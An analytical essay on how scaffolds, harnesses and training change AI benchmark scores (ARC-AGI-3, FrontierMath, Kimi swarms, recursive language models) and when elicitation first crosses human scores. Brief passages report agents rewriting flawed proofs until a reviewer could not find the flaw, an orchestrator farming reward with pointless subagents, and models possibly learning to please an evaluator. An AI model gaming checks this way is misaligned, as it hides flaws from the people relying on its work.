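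The reviewers sometimes caused problems. If an agent couldn't repair a flawed proof, it occasionally rewrote the argument until the reviewer could no longer find the flaw. In other cases, the agents never agreed and kept revising until the reasoning became nonsense. Huang and Yang's scaffold could presumably fail in similar ways, since it also revises a proof until a model accepts it.

The co-mathematician had a smaller lead over other companies' models than over its own. GPT-5.5 Pro had solved 19 of the 48 problems (39.6%) in April 2026, only four fewer than the co-mathematician solved in the result Zheng and colleagues published in May.

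It is hard to say how long that lead lasted, because Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark in June roughly doubled GPT-5.5's score. In September, four months after the co-mathematician's 48%, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports as 98%. But nobody has published a score for the co-mathematician on the corrected set, and some model may have matched the co-mathematician before September.

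### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid, has a few actions and gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation published 25 games as demonstrations and held back 110 harder ones, 55 of them in a semi-private set for testing commercial models.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a person:

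level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that matches human efficiency on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time before each move.

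A total score of 100% roughly means matching the human baseline on every level. The foundation first set that baseline at the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026. By April it was using the median among players who had completed the level. Under either baseline, every model scored below 1% at release.

Even the median baseline is more demanding than an average player's result, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A model can therefore score far below 100% and still outperform the average tester.

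#### Scaffolds that helped in one game and failed in another

Before release, the foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose scaffolds using three of the public games, then tried them on all 25. The results varied widely between games. In a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% in a scaffold from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

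The foundation concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that such scaffolds measure general ability poorly, because success on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. Someone who has seen the games can also write much of the solution into the scaffold. To show this, the foundation released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It therefore decided to give every model the same short prompt, with no tools, and to keep scaffolded results, which it doesn't normally verify, on a separate leaderboard.

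The foundation also concluded from TR87 that the way models received the games wasn't what held them back. This went too far, because one success showed only that a high score was possible in one game with that interface. The interface could still have been making the other games harder.

#### Two settings that changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the problem to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part.

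OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning between turns, and *compaction* summarises old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The higher score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for an average tester.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored. But Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the harder semi-private ones, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

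François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, responded by ruling out scaffolds that people had designed for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He accepted those that are general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them along with the cost. Companies would then be using different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue" but considered acceptable.

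#### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When GPT-6 Astra launched in September, the foundation published results from two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the semi-private results at every level of reasoning effort (costs here are rounded to the nearest $100):

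| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

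With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every effort setting. On the runs that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens, because the model could reuse what it had already learned instead of working it out again.

In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. That is only a guess, but it would fit OpenAI's account of what went wrong with Sol.

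The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface. That interface also provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% also came from the Standard harness, so comparisons over time should use Astra's 62.7% rather than the 99.9% that some reports use.

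The Provider Adapter instead measures how well the model works with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI uses those features in ChatGPT and Codex, and any customer can turn them on, so there is a good case for treating 99.9% as Astra's default score. On that view, the 37-point difference is how much the model loses in an unfamiliar scaffold rather than how much a clever scaffold adds.

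Either way, it isn't a post-release crossing, because both scores came out on launch day. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In the Standard harness it scored well below that baseline but probably outperformed an average tester, whose estimated score of 48% came from easier games. Astra was also far more expensive than a person. Averaged over 55 games, its best runs cost about $475 per game in the Standard harness and $342 with the Provider Adapter, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

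#### Claude Opus 5 in Nvidia's scaffold

Claude Opus 5 is a stronger candidate for a crossing. It scored 30.2% by default in July, and NVIDIA later reported that its AVO scaffold, which keeps track of a long task and helps the model recover from failures, raised the score to 100%. If Opus 5 really matched human efficiency on games that neither it nor AVO's designers had seen, this would be the largest true crossing of the four cases, and it would have come within about two months of the model's release.

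The strength of Nvidia's claim depends on which games it used and how it scored them. On the public games, even a replay of human moves scores 100%. TNW describes the result as clearing every level, which a model could do while using many more actions than a person. The claim is weak evidence until a run on the held-back games is verified.

The table below lists the cases. "Default" means the model's score without the added scaffold, except for Astra, where it means the score in the Standard harness.

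| Test and system | Human reference | Default | With scaffold | Cost | When a model did as well by default | Post-release crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's pipeline | Gold medal, 83.3% | 31.6% (best of 32) | 85.7% | Not reported | Unreleased laboratory systems within days; GPT-5 had not | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's system | 60% average | 31% | 54% | $30 per puzzle | December 2025 | No, below the human average |
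| ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 in Poetiq's system | 60% average | 52.9% (semi-private) | 75% (public) | Under $8 per puzzle | By March 2026 | Probably, on Poetiq's own figure |
| ARC-AGI-2, Land's system | 60% average | 52.9% (GPT-5.2) | 72.9% | $38.99 per puzzle | By March 2026 | Not strictly, as it used three models |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, AI co-mathematician | None | 19% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 48% | Not reported | By September 2026, on a corrected set | No |
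| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 in Nvidia's AVO | 100% baseline | 30.2% | 100% (Nvidia's figure) | Not reported | September 2026, if the Provider Adapter counts as default | Only if it holds on unseen games |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter | 100% baseline | 62.7% | 99.9% | $18,817 for the whole set | No model yet in the Standard harness | No, both scores came on launch day |

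## How later models are trained to do what scaffolds did

On ARC-AGI-2, models without scaffolds matched the best scaffolded scores within weeks or months. One possible reason is that developers notice which scaffolds work and train their next model to do the same things itself. That would repeat what happened with "think step by step", which began as a line in a prompt before developers trained models to reason that way without being told.

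Training can't absorb a whole scaffold, though. A model can learn what to put in a summary of its work, but a program still has to store the summary, delete the old text and start the next call. Training moves the judgement that a programmer used to supply into the weights, but the trained model may still need the software.

### Carrying forward the history of a long task

Scaffolds got around the limit on how much text a model can read at once (its *context window*) by summarising old history, which is called *compaction*. ReSum, a 2025 scaffold, for example, gave agents a tool for summarising their own history. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) points out that compaction assumes the model can safely forget some early details. If a summary leaves out an error message that matters 200 steps later, the model can't recover it unless the scaffold has kept the full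 text.

According to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025), the model was the company's first trained to work across several context windows through compaction. When a Codex session nears the context limit, the model condenses the session and continues in a fresh window, as many times as the task requires. OpenAI says it has seen the model work on a task for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

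The announcement doesn't describe the training method, but reinforcement learning could teach this in much the same way it taught models to recheck their arithmetic. Suppose a coding task spans three context windows and the reward depends on whether the final code passes its tests. The code would pass more often when the summaries kept the useful details, so training would make such summaries more likely.

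OpenAI's own figures show the new model improving on its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex, from 73.7% to 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, from 66.3% to 79.9% on SWE-Lancer (paid freelance programming jobs) and from 52.8% to 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But OpenAI also trained the new model on more kinds of work and ran it at a higher reasoning effort, so compaction's share of these gains is unknown. Measuring it would require testing both models with compaction on and off.

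Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares different models on the same scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts online, whatever its compaction budget. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Some of the improvement must come from the Opus models being better at searching in general. But a larger compaction budget helped Opus 4.5 and not Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the later models wrote more useful summaries.

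Unlike "think step by step", compaction became more useful as models got better at it. Testing without compaction would presumably underestimate Opus 4.6's ability more than Sonnet 4.5's.

A scaffold can also let the model keep notes in files. Anthropic reports that a folder for notes raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 60.4% to 67.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the search test with a fixed set of documents. Older models were poor at choosing what to write down. After 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only reached the second town and had 31 files, two of them with almost the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had 10 organised files, including one that listed lessons from its failures.

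### Dividing work among parallel agents

Early scaffolds with several agents mostly followed a plan a programmer had written in advance, such as having one agent search and another write. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, instead trained a model to decide when and how to split a task. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the result Agent Swarm. One copy of the model, the *orchestrator*, creates subagents, gives each a subtask and combines their findings.

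Moonshot used reinforcement learning on the orchestrator only. The subagents ran on earlier, frozen versions of the model, and training treated their output as information from outside, like a web page. Otherwise a failed task would leave it unclear whether the orchestrator had divided the work badly or a subagent had made a mistake. The reward for each attempt was

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

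Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards starting subagents, and r_finish rewards having them complete their subtasks. Without r_parallel, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. With r_parallel but not r_finish, it could collect reward by starting many pointless subagents. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end only the quality of the result counted.

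Moonshot also limited the time an attempt could take, measured in *critical steps*. For each stage of the work, this measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 20 steps, and then one step to write the answer. That makes 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 critical steps. Dividing the same 42 subagent steps evenly would cut the total to 1 + 14 + 1 = 16, while adding a fourth subagent with a trivial job would not reduce the total. Many training tasks were too long for one agent to finish within the limit, so splitting them helped even though the prompts didn't include instructions to do so.

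The table gives Moonshot's own results for the same trained model working alone and as a swarm.

| Benchmark | One agent | Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| BrowseComp, with the single agent's old history deleted when too long | 74.9 | 78.4 | 3.5 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts online) | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| Moonshot's in-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

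On BrowseComp, deleting old history gave the single agent 14.3 of the swarm's 17.8 extra points, leaving a gap of 3.5. Much of the swarm's benefit may therefore come from keeping each agent's history short, and Moonshot itself describes the swarm as a way of managing context. Anthropic found a similarly small effect with Opus 4.6, whose BrowseComp score rose by 2.8% over its best single-agent runs when it could start subagents. Context limits may also have inflated the swarm's gain on WideSearch. According to Moonshot's launch notes, on search tests other than BrowseComp it counted a task as failed if the history outgrew the context window.

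The swarm's clearer advantage is speed. Moonshot says the swarm reached the same quality on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. This speedup is measured in critical steps, which leave out all the work of the faster subagents, so it is not a reduction in total computation.

Both columns in the table use weights that had been through the swarm training, so they show what the swarm adds to this model but don't isolate the effect of the training. A direct test of the training would run the same software with a version of the model that hadn't received it. Moonshot reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, but accuracy on training tasks would probably have risen anyway. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) uses Moonshot's method as its main worked example and notes that the company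 disclosed too little for others to reproduce it.

Moonshot's K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.5's successor, K2.6.

### Proposing and checking several solutions

Many of the scaffolds that raised scores most had a model propose solutions and then check them. METR's Triframe rates several possible actions before each step, and Huang and Yang's olympiad scaffold sends every proof to a verifier. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes a similar scaffold that Anthropic built for long programming projects, with one agent that plans, one that writes the software and one that evaluates it.

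Reasoning training has absorbed part of what scaffolds did, because a model that stops to recheck a step is proposing and checking within a single chain of thought. There is much less evidence that training has absorbed parallel scaffolds, in which separate attempts compete. GPT-5.5 Pro has the same weights as GPT-5.5, so OpenAI's comparison of the two can't show whether training made the model better at proposing or judging solutions.

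Swarm training could eventually cover checking too. One of Moonshot's example subagents for Kimi is a fact checker, which the orchestrator creates as needed. But Moonshot's results don't separate the value of checking from the value of dividing up the work.

A separate checker can still be worth a lot of money to a programmer. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a blog post about Anthropic's three-agent scaffold, reports that Claude alone produced a decent prototype in 20 minutes for $9. With the scaffold, the same request took six hours and cost $200, but the result actually worked. This is only one example, and a fairer comparison would also give the single agent $200, since the scaffold run cost 22 times as much.

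### Whether scaffolds are temporary

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, called scaffolds "a crutch" in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, and predicted that better models would eventually make most of them unnecessary. His main example was the elaborate systems that developers built to get something like reasoning from GPT-4o by calling it many times. He said that once reasoning models existed, a plain question worked as well, and the extra structure in many ways made results worse. He advised developers not to spend six months on something that might be obsolete in six months.

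Brown's example fits what happened to Medprompt, but his prediction is narrower than it sounds. He accepts that scaffolds improve products now and that people have already built new ones on top of reasoning models. Even his ideal of no scaffold lets the model use other software as tools. In a board game, he would let it call a program that checks whether a move is legal, but would not let it take back an illegal move.

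Anthropic's engineers found that part of a scaffold became useless within one model generation. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, which they called "context anxiety", so they made the scaffold clear the context window at intervals. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Opus 4.5 didn't do this and that the resets had become "dead weight". The engineers recommend retesting every such assumption when a new model comes out.

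Sometimes removing a restriction helps more than adding a component. Scaffolds usually copy everything a tool returns into the model's context, even if the model needs only one column of a large table. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter these results first, its BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%, a 30% reduction in errors. Anthropic presents this as handing a decision to the model, but the 16-point gain is also an elicitation gap, because the weights stayed the same and anyone using the older set-up would have missed it.

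Anthropic doesn't expect scaffolds as a whole to vanish. It calls scaffold design "key to performance at the frontier of agentic coding", and its engineers say scaffolds built for a particular task still do very well in narrow areas. Anthropic sells such software, so it has an interest in this view. In *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, another commentary on the three-agent scaffold, a developer observes that some of the scaffold's parts mattered less with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, but that useful scaffolding had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared.

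Some parts of a scaffold also have nothing to do with a model's weaknesses. Anthropic's hosted service keeps passwords where code that Claude writes can't reach them, and it stores a complete log of each session outside the context window. Those protections are at least as necessary with a more capable model.

### Recursive language models

If stronger models make new scaffolds possible, the gap can reopen even as training closes old parts of it. The recursive language model, or RLM, is a good test of this idea. Despite the name, it is a scaffold that can go around an existing model. It works like this:

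1. The scaffold stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only basic facts about it, such as its length and the first few characters.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, search it or cut it into pieces.
3. That code can call a language model on each piece, for example in a loop over 1,000 entries, and save the answers in new variables.
4. The scaffold runs the code and returns a shortened version of whatever it prints.
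5. The model continues until it stores a final answer, which can be longer than its context window.

With ordinary subagents, the model has to write out each assignment, which isn't practical when there are thousands. In an RLM, a few lines of code can start them all. At a *recursion depth* of 1, that code can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths it can call further RLMs.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 in several scaffolds on four kinds of task. CodeQA consists of questions about large software projects, and BrowseComp-Plus requires combining facts from 1,000 documents. The answer depends on nearly every entry in a long list in OOLONG, and on nearly every pair of entries in OOLONG-Pairs.

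| Scaffold around GPT-5 | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5's zero on BrowseComp-Plus only means that the input, at 6 to 11 million tokens, doesn't fit into its 272,000-token window. The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair, because Zhang and colleagues had the much smaller GPT-5-nano write the summaries to save money. OpenCode, a general programming agent, did about as well as the RLM on three of the four tasks once it could read the text from a file.

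OOLONG-Pairs inputs, by contrast, are only about 32,000 tokens long, so GPT-5 could read them in full, yet it scored almost nothing alone or with compaction. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, far too many to work through in one chain of thought but easy to cover with code. The test has only 20 questions, but a rise from 0.1 to 58 or 76 is too large to be noise. This was an overhang, since the idea came out months after GPT-5 and worked without changing its weights.

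A weaker model got less out of the same scaffold. Increasing the depth from 1 to 3 lowered the score of Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight programming model, from 56 to 44 on CodeQA and from 48 to 32 on OOLONG, though it helped on BrowseComp-Plus. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and that at greater depth the failures of one call spread to the calls that depended on it. This supports the view that some scaffolds become worthwhile only once models are good enough to use them.

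An RLM can also help with long reasoning, but not reliably. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems made of many linked parts, it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. The chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but the maths score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding hints about how to break the problems down raised the overall score to 65.6%, and every subject then scored higher than with the plain model. Those hints supply part of the solution method, so the rise from 38.7% to 50.6% is the better estimate of what the scaffold adds on its own.

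Training then began to absorb this scaffold too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen3-8B on 1,000 selected RLM runs by the large Qwen3-Coder. As an RLM, the trained model scored a median of 28.3% higher, in relative terms, than the original model in the same scaffold across the four tasks, and it ran more than three times as fast. The training examples came from unrelated tasks, so the model had learned something general about using the scaffold. As with compaction, it still needed the Python session.

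### Models that depend on the scaffold they trained in

A model trained in one scaffold may learn habits that only work there. If its private reasoning always carries over to the next step, it doesn't need to write its plans down, so it would lose them in a scaffold that deletes the reasoning. This fits the ARC-AGI-3 results, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the neutral scaffold and up to 99.9% with OpenAI's own context features.

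Developers sometimes acknowledge that a model depends on its scaffold. OpenAI included tasks in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's training to make it a better collaborator in Codex, and it recommends the model only for programming work in Codex or similar environments. Moonshot ran Kimi K2.5 without its thinking mode on Terminal-Bench 2.0 because the way that mode manages context doesn't work with Terminus-2, the benchmark's default scaffold. Comparisons in Terminus-2 therefore can't test K2.5's thinking mode as Moonshot intended. This may not have lowered K2.5's score, since Moonshot says the model also got its best SWE-bench scores without thinking.

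A model doesn't always perform best in the scaffold it was trained in. In METR's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer time horizon in METR's own scaffold than in Codex. METR had improved its scaffold over many rounds on similar tasks, which may have mattered more than the model's familiarity with Codex.

How serious the problem is depends on how well trained habits carry over to new settings. Ashvin Nair, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI and now leads model development at Cursor, argued in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025) that reinforcement learning doesn't generalise beyond the kinds of task it covers. The RLM experiments are more encouraging. A small Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning to find two passages in texts of 64,000 tokens could then handle texts of a million tokens with eight passages to find.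 But the scaffold stayed the same, so the result is only weak evidence that a model could move to a different scaffold.

An outsider can therefore face an elicitation gap that the developer doesn't have. Access to the developer's scaffold and settings may be enough to close it.

### Tasks without an automatic check

Training should absorb the gains from scaffolds fastest on tasks where a program can check success. To train a model to write better summaries or divide work sensibly, a developer has to score thousands of attempts. A program can score code by running tests, and can score the answer to a search question by comparing it with the known answer. Nobody has an equally reliable way to score whether a web page looks good or a long report is well argued.

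Anthropic's three-agent scaffold is consistent with this, because it covers visual design as well as programming. Its separate evaluator is useful if the model rates its own work too highly, and written criteria can specify which qualities a person wants. A developer could use the same evaluator to provide training rewards, but the model might then learn to get high scores from the evaluator instead of making better designs.

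Brown disagrees that reinforcement learning works only where answers are easy to check. In the Latent Space interview, he pointed to Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. People use it a lot, and he says it does extremely well even though its task has no simple measure of success. This is reasonable evidence that training can improve such work. But he didn't compare Deep Research with an older model in a good scaffold, so his example doesn't show how much of a scaffold's role the training took over.

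Moonshot also trains on tasks of this kind, using a second model to grade the answers. Its Swarm Bench includes writing texts of more than 100,000 words, downloading files in bulk, and reading over 100 documents at a time. The swarm gained 16.7 points, but that figure combines all these tasks, and downloads are much easier to check than prose. A score for the writing tasks alone, with and without swarm training, would be a better test of whether training can absorb the gains from scaffolds on work that only people can judge.

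## What the remaining gap implies for sudden crossings after release

Training has made some old prompts useless and is taking over parts of what scaffolds did. This may make a released model less likely to reach a human score through better elicitation alone, but the likelihood also depends on how much each new model adds. A scaffold that adds one point will often produce the first score above a human's if the next model adds two points, but rarely if the next model adds ten.

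### A simple model of crossings

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a published result. Suppose each release raises the default score by r points, and people then find better elicitation that adds g points before the next release. Suppose also that human reference scores (an average test-taker's, an expert's, a gold-medal cut-off) are evenly spaced along the scale.

Take a model that scores D by default. Elicitation raises the record to D + g, and then the next model scores D + r by default. If g is smaller than r, elicitation is the first to pass every human score between D and D + g, and the next model is the first to pass those between D + g and D + r. Because the human scores are evenly spaced,

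share first crossed by elicitation = g / r

If g is at least as large as r, the next model's default score is no higher than the score people already got from the old model through elicitation. Every new record, and therefore every first crossing, then comes from elicitation.

In each row below, default scores rise by 10 points a year.

| Points per release (r) | Later gain (g) | Releases per year | First crossed by elicitation | Longest possible lead over the next model |
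|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 12 months |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 12 months |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 50% | 2.4 months |

From the first row to the last, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1, but elicitation's share of first crossings rises from 40% to 50%. So a smaller gap doesn't make crossings from elicitation rarer if releases also become smaller and more frequent.

More frequent releases make sudden crossings after release matter less. A scaffold could pass a human score almost a year before any model did so by default if there were one release a year, but at most about ten weeks before if there were five.

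### How often the leading model changes

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model has the highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the jumps between leaders as faster but smaller than before.

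The published scores give a rough value for r. The record rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. It took six steps, counting models released on the same day as one step, so the average step was about 1.9 points. If later elicitation added only half a point to each leader, it would cause about 27% of the first crossings.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the record has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. If all 15 points came in one yearly release, the same half-point gain would account for only about 3% of first crossings.

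The step size is uncertain because Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Counting only clear changes would give fewer, larger steps, so elicitation's share would be lower.

Some of these steps also include gains from elicitation that the developer sold from the start. GPT-5.5 scored 158.6, 0.7 points above the previous record, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which adds parallel computation to the same model, scored 2.7 points higher still. Most of the 3.4-point increase came from extra computation rather than new weights, although the margins of error on both scores are wide. Because OpenAI offered Pro mode at launch, any human score that GPT-5.5 Pro passed counts as crossed on release day.

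### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that g stays the same when releases become more frequent, since people then have less time to improve each model's results. Suppose elicitation adds e points a month, default scores rise by s points a month, and a new model comes out every T months. Then g = e × T and r = s × T, so T cancels out:

g / r = e / s

In that case, releasing models more often than once a year doesn't change elicitation's share. If people need a full year to find one point, they find only 0.2 points in the 2.4 months between releases, so with r = 2 the share stays at 10%.

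Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether an old scaffold works with a new model. Poetiq could put GPT-5.2 into its ARC-AGI-2 scaffold within weeks because the scaffold already existed. Developers can't design a scaffold around a new model's particular strengths, as METR did for o1-preview, until they have access to the model. The true share probably lies between the two versions.

The gap also varies between tasks. Suppose r is 2 and the average gap is 2, so the formula gives 100%. If the gap is 4 points on half the tasks and zero on the other half, elicitation makes all the first crossings on the first half and none on the second, or 50% overall. Using the average gap can therefore overestimate how common such crossings are and make it harder to see which tasks are likely to have them.

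Real benchmarks rarely have evenly spaced human scores either. Many have only one, so the chance of a crossing depends heavily on how far below it the model starts. On ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq's scaffold added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro without reaching the human average, while GPT-5.2 needed only about seven points to reach it. To judge whether a particular crossing is likely, an evaluator should compare the gap with the model's distance from the human score, not with r.

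### Converting a gap into months

Another way to judge a gap is to ask how long ordinary progress would take to deliver the same improvement. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, and a scaffold multiplies it by k. Then

months of progress = d × log₂(k)

A scaffold that multiplies task length by 1.5 adds log₂(1.5), or about 0.58, doublings. That equals about 4.1 months of progress if task length doubles every seven months, or about 2.3 months if it doubles every four.

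| Task length multiplied by | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 months | 1.1 months |
| 1.5 | 4.1 months | 2.3 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 7 | 20 months | 11 months |

The pace differs between fields. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete doubled roughly every eight months, and it treated that doubling time as an upper bound. At that pace, a factor of 1.5 would equal at most 4.7 months of progress.

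The benefit in the first row is small enough that METR's comparison of Claude Code with a plain ReAct loop could easily have missed it. The last row matches AISI's later estimate for raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million. That estimate is rough, but even a factor of 3 rather than 7 would be worth over six months at the faster pace, far more than the commercial scaffolds seem to have added on METR's tasks.

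The conversion to months counts the whole trend as progress in default performance. Published trends also include some improvement in evaluators' scaffolds, so the models themselves are probably improving a little more slowly than the trend. A given scaffold would then be worth slightly more months of progress than the table shows.

### A forecast that separated weak from strong elicitation

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made two forecasts for the same benchmarks. One assumed a simple scaffold, and the other followed the best publicly reported results, whatever scaffold produced them.

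The method first fitted a straight line to the ratings of leading models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and extended the line to future release dates. It then fitted an S-shaped curve linking those ratings to benchmark scores. In tests on past data from other benchmarks, its typical error for leading models was about 9.5 percentage points.

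The low forecast used results from 17 models, each given a command line, Python and a file editor. Each run was limited to 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The high forecast combined these results with scores from public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Low, January 2026 | High, January 2026 | 90% reached, low | 90% reached, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
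| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

In the forecasts, strong elicitation is worth 22 months of progress on SWE-bench Verified but only six on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think the difference was smaller on Cybench because people had put far less effort into improving scores there. A small measured gap may therefore only mean that few people have tried to raise scores on that benchmark.

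The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was much too low. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, eight months before the forecast date, scored 67% with only a command-line tool, according to a commenter on the forum LessWrong. That is 13 points above the forecast. The high forecast was closer but somewhat too high, at least judging by developers' own results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 81% in February 2026, though someone may have got a higher score with a better scaffold.

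The forecast difference between weak and strong elicitation was 33 points. The same commenter compares Opus 4's 67% with a higher figure of 74%, a difference of only seven points. The gap shrank mostly because plain set-ups improved much faster than expected, as we would expect if training had absorbed the gains from prompting.

The test is confounded, though. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models from before reasoning training and warned that o1's approach might make the forecasts too conservative. The low forecast could therefore have failed because training absorbed what scaffolds did, gave models new abilities, or both. Newer models also reason at length by default, so using a simple scaffold no longer keeps computation low.

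By September 2026, three models had passed 90% in a simple loop, at least 16 months ahead of the low forecast. Memorised solutions may explain some of that, but the 67% in 2025 was already well above the forecast.

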